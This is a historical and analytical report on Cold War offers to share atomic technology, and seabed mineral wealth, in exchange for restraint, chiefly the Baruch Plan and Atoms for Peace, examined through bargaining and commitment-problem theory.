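# Historical promises to share future technological wealth in exchange for restraint

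## What does it mean to trade future wealth for restraint now?

A state that could build nuclear weapons agrees not to, and in return the states that already have nuclear technology promise it reactors, fuel and training in the years ahead. Since 1945 governments have proposed several such bargains, covering more than one technology. In this report, the promiser is the side that offers a share of the future benefits, and the recipient is the side that must hold back in return. Restraint means not building, testing, mining or deploying something that a state otherwise could.

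Three cases make up most of the record. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Under the plan, an international body would have run the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, countries would have forgone bombs of their own, and all would have shared in the peaceful uses.

In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 grew out of it. Under that treaty, most states have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament.

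The last case is the deep seabed. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals there as the "common heritage of mankind", a resource that no state owns and that states must use for the benefit of all. The roles are less clearly divided than in the nuclear cases, because the industrial states with the mining technology had both to share the proceeds and to refrain from mining on their own terms. In return, they stood to gain an undisputed legal claim to a site.

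### How the bargain differs from threats, purchases and aid

The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), distinguished promises from threats by what the recipient expects when the other side starts to press. An offer that improves on that expectation is a promise, and one that would leave the recipient worse off than it expected is a threat. The same words can therefore be either. "No reactor unless you sign" is a promise to a government that never expected a reactor, and a threat to a government that had counted on buying one. The two sides may also disagree about whether an offer is a promise or a threat. Baldwin's example was American foreign aid, which many Americans saw as a reward and many recipients did not.

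Baldwin also pointed out that threats tend to burden the threatener more when they fail, because the threatener then has to carry them out. Promises tend to burden the promiser more when they succeed, because a promiser that gets the restraint it asked for has to deliver the reward. Someone who doubts they will succeed can safely make a threat bigger, but will be tempted to make a promise smaller.

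Ordinary aid involves no exchange. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner 1999) sets three conditions for an inducement: the sender must transfer a benefit relative to the status quo, demand something in return, and define that demand clearly. By that standard, the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, was not an inducement, because the United States initially attached no demands to it. Giving money in the general hope that a country will become friendlier over the long run does not qualify either.

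A promise of future wealth differs from an immediate payment only in its timing, but the timing matters a great deal. Drezner observed that unless both sides deliver at once, one of them will at some point have what it wants and must decide whether to honour its part. When the promise is of future technological wealth, the wait can last decades. The recipient holds back from the first day, while the promiser pays when the reactors run or the mines open, which may never happen.

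### When should a state accept?

A simple condition describes the recipient's choice. It agrees only if

p × d^T × B ≥ L

B is the benefit that the deal brings beyond what the recipient could obtain alone. T is the number of years until delivery. The yearly discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now; at 0.95, each year of waiting reduces the present value by five percent. p is the probability that both the promiser keeps its word and the technology yields any benefit. L is the security or advantage that the recipient loses by holding back.

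As a purely hypothetical example, if B is 100, d is 0.95, T is 20 years and p is 0.3, discounting reduces the 100 to about 36, and the 30 percent chance reduces that to about 10.8. A state that would lose 15 by holding back would refuse. If delivery came after 5 years and p were 0.7, the same 100 would be worth about 54, and the state would accept.

Faster delivery can partly make up for a lack of trust. This state would need to put the chance of payment at 42 percent or more to accept delivery in 20 years, but only 19 percent for delivery in 5 years. An impatient government can have reason to refuse even a promise that is certain to be kept. If it discounts the future at ten percent a year, a certain 100 in 20 years is worth about 12 today, which is less than 15.

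The condition also suggests one reason these bargains are hard to strike where they matter most. A state with strong laboratories and an active weapons programme can obtain much of the technology by itself, so B is small, and it gives up a great deal by stopping, so L is large. A state with no programme should sign gladly, since its B is large and its L is small, but it has little weapons work to stop.

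All this assumes that a government can weigh electricity or mining revenue against security on a single scale. Some governments would say that no amount of electricity or revenue makes up for a serious loss of security, which amounts to setting L higher than any B on offer.

### Why the promiser may not pay

So far we have treated p as a given number, but the promiser controls a large part of it, and the bargain itself may change the promiser's reasons to pay.

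Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A settlement better for both sides exists, but one side will later have a reason to break it, nobody can force that side to comply, and the other side knows this. His main case is a rising state that faces a declining one. The rising state would gladly promise moderation to avoid an attack while it is still weak, but once it is strong, it will ask for whatever its new strength can get.

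In Fearon's model, this happens without bad intentions. The two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and each would like to avoid a war. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two parties dividing a stream of benefits period by period, and finds that bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by cooperating. Each party can take a costly step, such as a war or a coup, to lock in a share for good. The party that is growing stronger can hand over everything in the current period, but for later periods it can credibly promise only what would remain after it took the amount it could by then secure for itself. If the most it can offer across all periods is less than what the other party can lock in today, the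 other party acts today.

In another invented example, the stream is worth 1 a year, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. Acting on its own now, the promiser could secure 10 and the recipient 6, so cooperation would save the remaining 4. A split of 12 and 8 would suit both. But next year the promiser will be able to secure 16. From then on it can credibly leave the recipient no more than 4, which is worth 3.8 today. Even with all of this year's 1 added, the best credible offer is worth only 4.8. The recipient can secure 6 by acting now, so it does not wait.

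Fearon and Powell wrote about war, but their argument can be extended to technology by treating building the weapon or joining the race, instead of attacking, as the recipient's costly move. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to states that compete over advanced AI. The political scientist William Spaniel extended the argument to nuclear weapons in a talk at Stanford, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016). Rivals can usually find concessions large enough to persuade a state not to build the bomb. But if that state expects to lose the ability to build one, it must also expect the concessions to stop, because its rival will have no more reason to make them. A promise to share future technological wealth is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the technology meant to fund the payment may also make the promiser strong enough to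 withhold it.

Restraint can also shift power by itself. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. A weapons programme is similar in that a state that gives it up has less to bargain with in the next round.

In the acceptance condition, a patient recipient values a distant payment more highly. In Fearon's model, however, patience makes a breakdown more likely, because a patient state also gives more weight to all the later years in which it will be the weaker party. These results are consistent if L is understood as a loss that recurs every year, since patience then increases the weight of both the promised payment and the losses from restraint.

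Fearon noted that such a promise is more believable if the rising state can reliably transfer some of the sources of its new strength, and he interpreted the old European practice of territorial "compensation" this way. Powell, building on Fearon's later work, showed that bargaining over something like strategic territory breaks down when one concession causes a large jump in power, while a series of small concessions need not end in a fight. That is an argument for splitting restraint and payment into small, matching instalments.

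A promiser who simply pays early takes on the risk that the other side will renege. Drezner's example is the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea, in which fuel oil and investment in two civilian reactors came first and the most important inspections were to come years later. By late 1998 there were signs that North Korea would renege.

### Why reactors and bombs share their materials

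Early payment has a further drawback with nuclear technology, which is dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and military ends. Reactors and bombs both depend on fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope needed, uranium-235, so power companies and bomb-makers usually need to enrich it, which means raising that share. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 percent or more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that getting to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapons-grade material. Operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make bomb material, and engineers need much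 the same training for either job. Once a country can enrich uranium, it can often produce enough for a weapon within months, as CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* explains. Plutonium offers another route, because it forms inside reactors as they burn uranium, and a well-established chemical process separates it from the spent fuel.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), an early American plan better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". It argued that a bargain based only on pledges not to make bombs would leave each country with nothing to rely on except its neighbours' good faith, and that the suspicion that a neighbour was cheating would itself be a strong reason to start a secret programme.

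Dual use therefore undermines early delivery as a remedy. A running reactor reassures the recipient more than the promise of one in 20 years, but it also provides trained staff and spent fuel, which make it easier for the recipient to leave the deal. An enrichment plant would make leaving much easier still. Seabed mining has no close equivalent to this problem, since nobody learns how to make a weapon by receiving a share of the revenue from metals.

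### Four tests

Whether a bargain of this kind worked is really several questions, and a case can do well on some of them and badly on others. The same four tests apply to each case:

1. Did the recipient accept the offer?
2. Did the benefits arrive?
3. Did restraint follow?
4. Did restraint follow because of the benefits?

The fourth question is by far the hardest to answer, because it depends on what the recipient would have done without the deal. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gave the standard warning. Other scholars had found that states generally comply with their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

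A government that never wanted a bomb can easily meet the acceptance condition. It loses almost nothing by renouncing one, so it will sign for a modest benefit or none. It then passes the first and third tests, and it passes the second too if it receives a research reactor, even though the offer may not have changed any decision. Better evidence comes from states that had the means to build a bomb and some reason to do so, but stopped or held off while the benefits were at stake.

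## What did the Baruch Plan offer the Soviet Union, and why did Moscow refuse?

In December 1945, the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow and proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission a month later. It was to find ways to share basic science, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect states that followed the rules against those that broke them. People at the time called this aim "international control", meaning that an international body would govern atomic energy.

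James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare a proposal for the Commission. The committee relied on five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was their leading scientist. They finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March 1946. The State Department published it as a basis for discussion, not as a statement of policy, but Bernard Baruch kept most of its structure in the official American plan he presented in June.

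### An owner instead of an inspector

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that no inspection system could reliably enforce a promise to use reactors only for heat and power while rival states ran them. Inspectors would have to work out whether the operators meant to put their plutonium into bombs. The report therefore proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states. If only an international body could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would break the rules as soon as it opened, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

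The proposed Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium in quantity. Only its laboratories could work on atomic explosives. It would also take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. States and private companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and research, build small research reactors, and eventually run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority.

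This would have left about half of all atomic power in national hands. The Authority's plants would produce large amounts of energy while making fissile material, and the consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a "safe" national reactor would require about one from a "dangerous" international one.

The Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and the consultants did not expect United Nations guards to hold off the host's army. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within reach. They estimated that a country that seized a plant would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

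This arrangement limited benefit sharing. In its chapter on the Authority's policies, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that strategy would decide which countries got the big plants, even if other countries needed the electricity more. The host country could choose the site within its borders. It would buy the power at the plant, at a price still to be settled, and distribute it as it liked. For the safe reactors, the report suggested competitive bidding, in which a country without coal or rivers would bid more than one with plenty of either. That may be an efficient way to allocate reactors, but countries would have been buying atomic power at a regulated price, with no free share of the proceeds.

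### The trouble with denatured fuel

States could run their own power reactors only because the consultants believed the Authority could "denature" the fuel. This meant mixing the fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that it would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Isotopes of one element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. For uranium, the obvious additive is the common isotope, uranium-238, and a government would have to enrich the fuel to reverse the mixing.

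*Time* magazine called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, but the report itself cautioned that a country with enough engineering skill could remove the additive, and that new discoveries might make even denatured material usable in a weapon. The consultants guessed that a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

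The public overestimated the protection that denaturing offered, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, convened twelve of its experts. The State Department (1946) released their statement on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in April. They estimated that a country without a separation plant would probably need one to three years to build one and recover enough material for a significant number of bombs, while a country that already had a plant would need only some months. They therefore advised against counting on even one year's warning without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. With some materials, they added, denaturing would only make the bomb much weaker, but they still expected it to be of some help within a wider system of control.

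*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the whole episode, argues that denaturing was a speculative technical fix that later experience has not borne out. The low-enriched fuel used in most power reactors gives similar protection today, but only against countries that cannot enrich it further.

This weakened the offer. Leased fuel for national power stations was the plan's largest material benefit, and its safety depended on denaturing. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to keep the power reactors for itself or police them closely, and the consultants had designed the scheme to avoid relying on such policing.

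### How much wealth was on offer?

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* took its forecast of the benefits from an unpublished study by a panel of four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer. The panel saw no serious shortage of nuclear fuel, even for producing heat and power on the scale of world consumption at the time. But it regarded atomic power largely as "a supplement to existing sources" rather than a competitor to coal or oil, and saw no scientific basis for reactors small enough for cars or aircraft. It thought demonstration plants could run within a few years, but that fitting them into the economy would take much longer. The panel also thought atomic energy would probably be worth more as a research tool than as a source of power, and that its greatest benefit might be in treating cancer or understanding biology.

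Countries would also have to wait several years for their own power reactors, until the Authority's plants had made enough fuel. The Soviet Union could therefore expect radioactive materials for its hospitals and laboratories fairly soon, and some electricity much later, at a price it would have to negotiate. That was a modest inducement for a country rebuilding after a destructive war.

The consultants saw the benefits mainly as a way to make the Authority work, not really as a reward for restraint. They feared that a body that only policed others would attract the sort of men who had joined the "prohibition squads" that enforced the American ban on alcohol. One that also designed reactors could recruit able young people, as the airlines did. It would also stay competent, whereas inspectors who did no development work would soon be unable to recognise a new route to a bomb.

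The United States mainly offered to end its own atomic monopoly. The consultants observed that while all the plants were in the United States, other nations could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or their own secret programmes for security against atomic attack. Once the plan was in full operation, no state would own atomic bombs, fissile material or the plants that produced it. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the United States Congress, Wu (1972) likewise found that concern about military uses of atomic energy had pushed peaceful uses into the background.

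The offer was worth only as much to Moscow as it added to what the Soviet Union could get alone, and the Soviet Union could end the American monopoly by building its own bomb. The consultants told their American readers that the monopoly would not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science administrators, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials in Washington expected the lead to last much longer, including Groves, who believed that the Soviet Union lacked the necessary high-grade uranium and precision industry.

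The two sides therefore had reason to value the same concession very differently. Many Americans thought they were offering to give up a long-lasting advantage. To a government that expected to have its own bomb soon, the offer was worth only the few years it might save. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after Baruch presented his plan, and the consultants had expected their scheme to take "a period of years" to become fully effective.

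### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Baruch, a financier, as the American representative largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and obtained the power to shape policy. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his address to the Commission on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority, its control of the dangerous plants and the idea of spreading them around the world. The consultants had wanted the Authority to operate every uranium mine, but Baruch left the form of control open and asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state business.

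Baruch's biggest addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such a punishment in the Security Council, and he wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for long debates.

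The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in most United Nations bodies, so the veto was its main legal protection there. The veto's military value was doubtful, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could take whatever action they chose, including war, regardless of the voting rules. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had praised the clause removing the veto so highly in public that he could no longer give it up. The clause made the plan harder for Moscow to accept and added little to American security.

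### Who had to go first?

The General Assembly had asked the Commission to work in stages, each building enough confidence for the next. It had not specified what each side would have to do at each stage.

Baruch wanted the Authority, as one of its earliest tasks, to gather complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would reveal its secrets gradually, sharing enough during the talks for others to understand its proposals, more once states had ratified the treaty, and the rest as the later stages required. It would wait until the control system was working and the punishments were in place before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its full know-how.

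The survey of raw materials formally applied to every country. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and reveal how much uranium it had, which would also have helped Washington estimate how many bombs the Soviets could make. The United States would have opened its own deposits too, but kept its bombs, factories and skilled staff in place. If the scheme had collapsed at that point, the Americans would have kept their weapons and gained intelligence they badly wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could abandon the process partway through without losing much.

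The problem they attribute to Baruch was already present in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Its chapter on the transition made control of raw materials the Authority's first job and assured American readers that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the effort collapsed partway through. That was a good argument to put to Congress, but Soviet officials could read it too. The report was more flexible than Baruch about the later steps and left most of their timing to negotiation. It also warned that the Authority might never begin operating if the United States released information too cautiously.

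Wallace made the best-known criticism of the staging in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. In a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe reproduce, he wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium and thorium. The United States, he argued, held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Yet it was asking Moscow to show both cards immediately, and would decide afterwards whether to continue.

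In his letter *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) also listed what other countries could see the United States doing while it talked about control. It was spending $13 billion on its armed forces, testing atomic bombs at Bikini and making more of them. He asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb and it also had air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts. He wanted a treaty setting out "a definite sequence of events".

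The letter became public in September, and Truman demanded Wallace's resignation. In October, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch called Wallace's account of the plan "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the deadlock.

Baruch's speech partly answered this objection by allowing for a charter that fixed the stages in advance. An American government that stopped halfway would then have broken a treaty, but nobody could have forced it to continue, because it would still have had the bombs. This is a simple form of the commitment problem, in which the recipient must show restraint early and the promiser delivers last.

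Reversing the order would have moved the risk to the United States. It had cut its army sharply after the war, and many of its officials believed that only the bomb could deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. If the United States had given up the bomb first, it would have had no assurance that the inspections would follow.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed just such a reversal on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) called for a ban on making and using atomic weapons. According to a press report of the time, the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would have three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws with severe penalties. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific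 information and another would see that states observed the ban. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy. The Soviet plan required full American restraint within three months and provided very little means of checking whether Soviet laboratories were working on a bomb. Moscow would even have benefited from American science while giving up almost nothing. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe Soviet leaders did not expect anyone to accept the plan, and proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

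Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a deadlock over sequence, in which the Americans wanted control before they reduced their arsenal and the Soviets wanted a ban before serious talks about control. That summer, Gromyko told a committee that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a wire report of 31 July on Papers Past. He also denied that the Soviet plan left punishment entirely to national governments, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reported that Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied with examples of weapons bans that states had broken, including old prohibitions on poisoning wells and firing explosive projectiles.

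Moscow's language changed in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the shift through cables from Stalin's files. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to warn his superiors that they appeared to oppose all verification and that this weakened their position. About two weeks later, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent control with special inspection bodies within the framework of the Security Council. Skobeltsyn's letter suggests that Moscow changed its language at least partly to stop losing the public argument.

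### The vote and Gromyko's reply

Baruch pushed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing his main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour. Kihss (1946) covered the session for the *New York Herald Tribune* in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make some of their own decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over sanctions.

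This vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, though some accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, place it in the Security Council. Two abstentions could not block the report in the Commission. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for another report.

In a letter to Baruch, Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The ten votes are weaker evidence of fairness than he suggested, because none of the nine countries that joined the United States had a bomb to give up, and most were its allies or friends. The vote also showed Moscow how an international authority might divide when American and Soviet interests clashed.

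Gromyko raised that concern when the Security Council took up the Commission's report. His speech of 5 March 1947 is the most direct Soviet answer to the idea of sharing the benefits of atomic energy. He objected that an Authority which owned and managed plants inside a country would interfere in its economic life, and that states could not reconcile such powers with their sovereignty. He likened the Authority to an international trust, a business combine that divides its profits according to each partner's shares. He said the Soviet Union would face a majority in the Authority whose goodwill it could not count on, and would not let that majority decide the fate of its economy.

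The comparison with a trust was unfair in some respects. The consultants had not proposed to pay dividends or to give votes in proportion to capital, and they wanted to recruit the Authority's staff from many nations. But Gromyko had found a real weakness, because the Authority would decide which countries got large power plants, how much fuel each could lease and on what terms. A government that relied on atomic electricity would depend on those decisions, and the majority's power over it would grow as the benefits became more valuable.

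This helps explain why a larger economic offer might not have helped much. More reactors run by the Authority would have meant more wealth to a government that trusted it, but to the Soviet leadership they also meant more foreign control over its planned economy. In a later example from the Wilson Center's collection, Moscow drafted instructions in November 1948 for its delegates on a proposed system of national quotas for atomic production. It held that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

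### Did Stalin ever mean to accept?

Gromyko's arguments about sovereignty probably did not decide the matter, though he may have fully believed them. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but he warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to attack the American plan while presenting a coherent alternative.

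Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on a bomb of his own. This is strong testimony because Gromyko had conducted the negotiations, though it is a recollection. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, we cannot infer from his refusal what he would have done if they had offered to give them up first.

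Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough, or nearly enough, to produce it. Stalin wanted a bomb and opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed military secrets that Moscow thought vital. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, and the two governments were quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They can imagine it succeeding only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or the two powers had been equally strong. They acknowledge that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

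The United States could arguably have made a better offer than Baruch's. The State Department's plan of December 1945 let a new stage begin before the previous one was complete, so a less rigid sequence was at least conceivable in Washington. The United States could have promised to stop making bombs on the day the geologists started work, which would have been closer to the small, matching instalments that work better in Powell's model. It could also have left the veto in place. Wu's study describes negotiations marked by excessive American reliance on a technical plan and a lack of attention to Soviet requirements.

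American sincerity is also open to doubt. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had for international control by mid-1946 and negotiated for propaganda from then on. They describe Baruch and his team as committed only to a deal that required no substantial American compromise. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. Others in Washington were more sincere. The consultants seem to have believed their scheme could work, and Wallace gave up his cabinet post over his views on Russia.

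Secrecy about the size of the American atomic stockpile made it harder to design a better offer, because officials who did not know how small the stockpile was could hardly judge what they would lose by freezing it. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the United States had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven. Even Truman did not have a clear idea of the total.

On balance, the evidence suggests that no feasible offer in 1946 would have stopped the Soviet programme. Stalin had started it before any plan existed, and even a fairer sequence of steps would have required him to admit inspectors and rely on American good faith. Still, a better offer would have tested his intentions, which Baruch's did not. Baruch offered little wealth, and it would have come late and under the control of others, so the Soviet refusal is weak evidence about whether a large and reliable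 share of future benefits can secure restraint.

### The four tests

The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan. The Commission produced two more reports and admitted in the last, in May 1948, that it had reached a stalemate. It suspended its talks in November 1949.

The Baruch Plan also failed the second test, because the Atomic Development Authority was never created and so never leased fuel or delivered electricity.

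Restraint did not follow either. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. Britain and France, which had both voted for the plan, tested their first bombs in 1952 and 1960.

The fourth test does not arise, because there was no restraint to explain.

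## What did Atoms for Peace offer, and who took it up?

Four years after the United Nations talks on the Baruch Plan ended, President Eisenhower asked for far less than Baruch had. In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the "Governments principally involved", including the Soviet Union, start handing over uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

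The agency would guard this "bank" and give out the material for medicine, agriculture and especially electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". Countries would keep their own mines, plants and bombs. Eisenhower admitted that the first contributions would be small. But he saw a "great virtue" in a scheme that could start before countries agreed on worldwide inspection, one of the issues over which the 1946 negotiations had failed.

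### How a fuel bank might slow an arms race

A government that deposited enough fissile material for ten bombs could make ten fewer. One of Eisenhower's four aims was to "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". Stockpiles would shrink only if deposits exceeded new production, and smaller deposits would just slow their growth.

Slower growth in the two arsenals might still have been worthwhile. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) quotes a January 1953 estimate by a State Department panel that the Soviet Union would need between 600 and 15,000 bombs to destroy the American economy beyond recovery. The panel thought the Soviet Union might have 600 within a few years. Anyone who took that threshold seriously had a reason to want Soviet plutonium put into storage, even if American plutonium had to be stored too.

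The plan's effect on the nuclear balance depended on how much material each side contributed, which Eisenhower left to private talks. Even if the United States had given far more, the Soviet Union could have ended up further behind relative to the United States. In 1953 the United States had 1,436 warheads and the Soviet Union about 120, a ratio of twelve to one. If the Soviet Union had deposited enough material for 50 bombs and the United States enough for 250, their stocks would have fallen to the equivalent of 70 and 1,186 warheads, and the American lead would have grown to about seventeen to one.

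Eisenhower was also addressing two audiences with different interests. He asked the Soviet Union to give up bomb material, but most of the resulting wealth would go to other countries. Moscow stood to gain a calmer rivalry and a share of the credit. He offered reactors and electricity to states without the bomb, without asking them to pledge anything in return. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal draft from October 1956, notes that he did not explicitly mention safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect diversion to weapons, but the draft calls the need for them "at least implicit".

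Sophia Hatz and a co-author, writing about proposals to copy Atoms for Peace for AI, describe a "grand bargain" in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. That description fits later policy better than it fits Eisenhower's speech.

### Moscow's answer

The Soviet government wanted to discuss banning nuclear weapons. When John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, opened private talks in January 1954, it agreed to them on condition that every second meeting dealt with a ban. At the end of the month Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, handed Dulles a draft declaration in which five powers would unconditionally renounce the use of nuclear weapons.

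Molotov delivered the detailed rejection in Geneva on 27 April. He argued that governments would deposit a small part of their material while most of it still went into bombs. He added that production was growing so fast that the deposits would not reduce the number of new weapons, so a bank might create only the appearance of disarmament. The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) includes the text of the rejection.

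Molotov also objected that power reactors make plutonium, turning what the Soviet note called "harmless" atomic materials into explosive ones. Spreading such reactors around the world would thus increase the supply of the explosive material that the bank was supposed to lock away.

He was right, and the American consultants of 1946 had based their whole plan on the same fact. Washington replied in May and July that engineers could devise ways to prevent diversion, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapons-grade material. It also said that the proposal had never been a measure to control atomic weapons. This was odd, because Eisenhower had named smaller stockpiles as one of his aims seven months earlier.

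The Soviet counter-offer, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, was no better. It would have left both arsenals intact, and the United States was relying on its own to deter a Soviet attack. CIA analysts thought Moscow mainly wanted to make it politically difficult for the Americans to use nuclear weapons first.

Moscow became more cooperative once Washington announced that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. In November 1954 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a ban as a precondition. In July 1955 it offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissile material, and by October it supported an agency that would hold material and employ inspectors. The State Department history suggests that talks among experts in Geneva that August may have helped change the Soviet position.

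Fifty kilograms was enough for a few bombs. According to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, the Soviet arsenal grew from 200 warheads in 1955 to 426 in 1956, and passed the panel's lower threshold of 600 in 1957. By 1960 the Soviet Union had 1,605 warheads and the United States had 20,434, each more than thirteen times its total in the year of the speech.

The United States had not planned to slow its nuclear build-up either. In October 1953, weeks before the speech, Eisenhower approved a defence strategy that cut spending and relied more heavily on nuclear weapons. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never jointly contributed to a bank of fissile material.

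### What Washington built instead

American officials expected the agency to take years, so they looked for something quicker. In August 1954 Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act to allow exports of nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. This was the first real exchange with the recipients, but it was narrow, because a country that kept this promise was still free to build a bomb from other materials.

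According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the United States soon opened a school of nuclear science at Argonne Laboratory, declassified hundreds of studies and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen countries. By the autumn of 1956 it had negotiated agreements with 39. In August 1955 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where the Americans released many of the declassified papers. The United States also helped friendly countries build small research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes but do not generate electricity.

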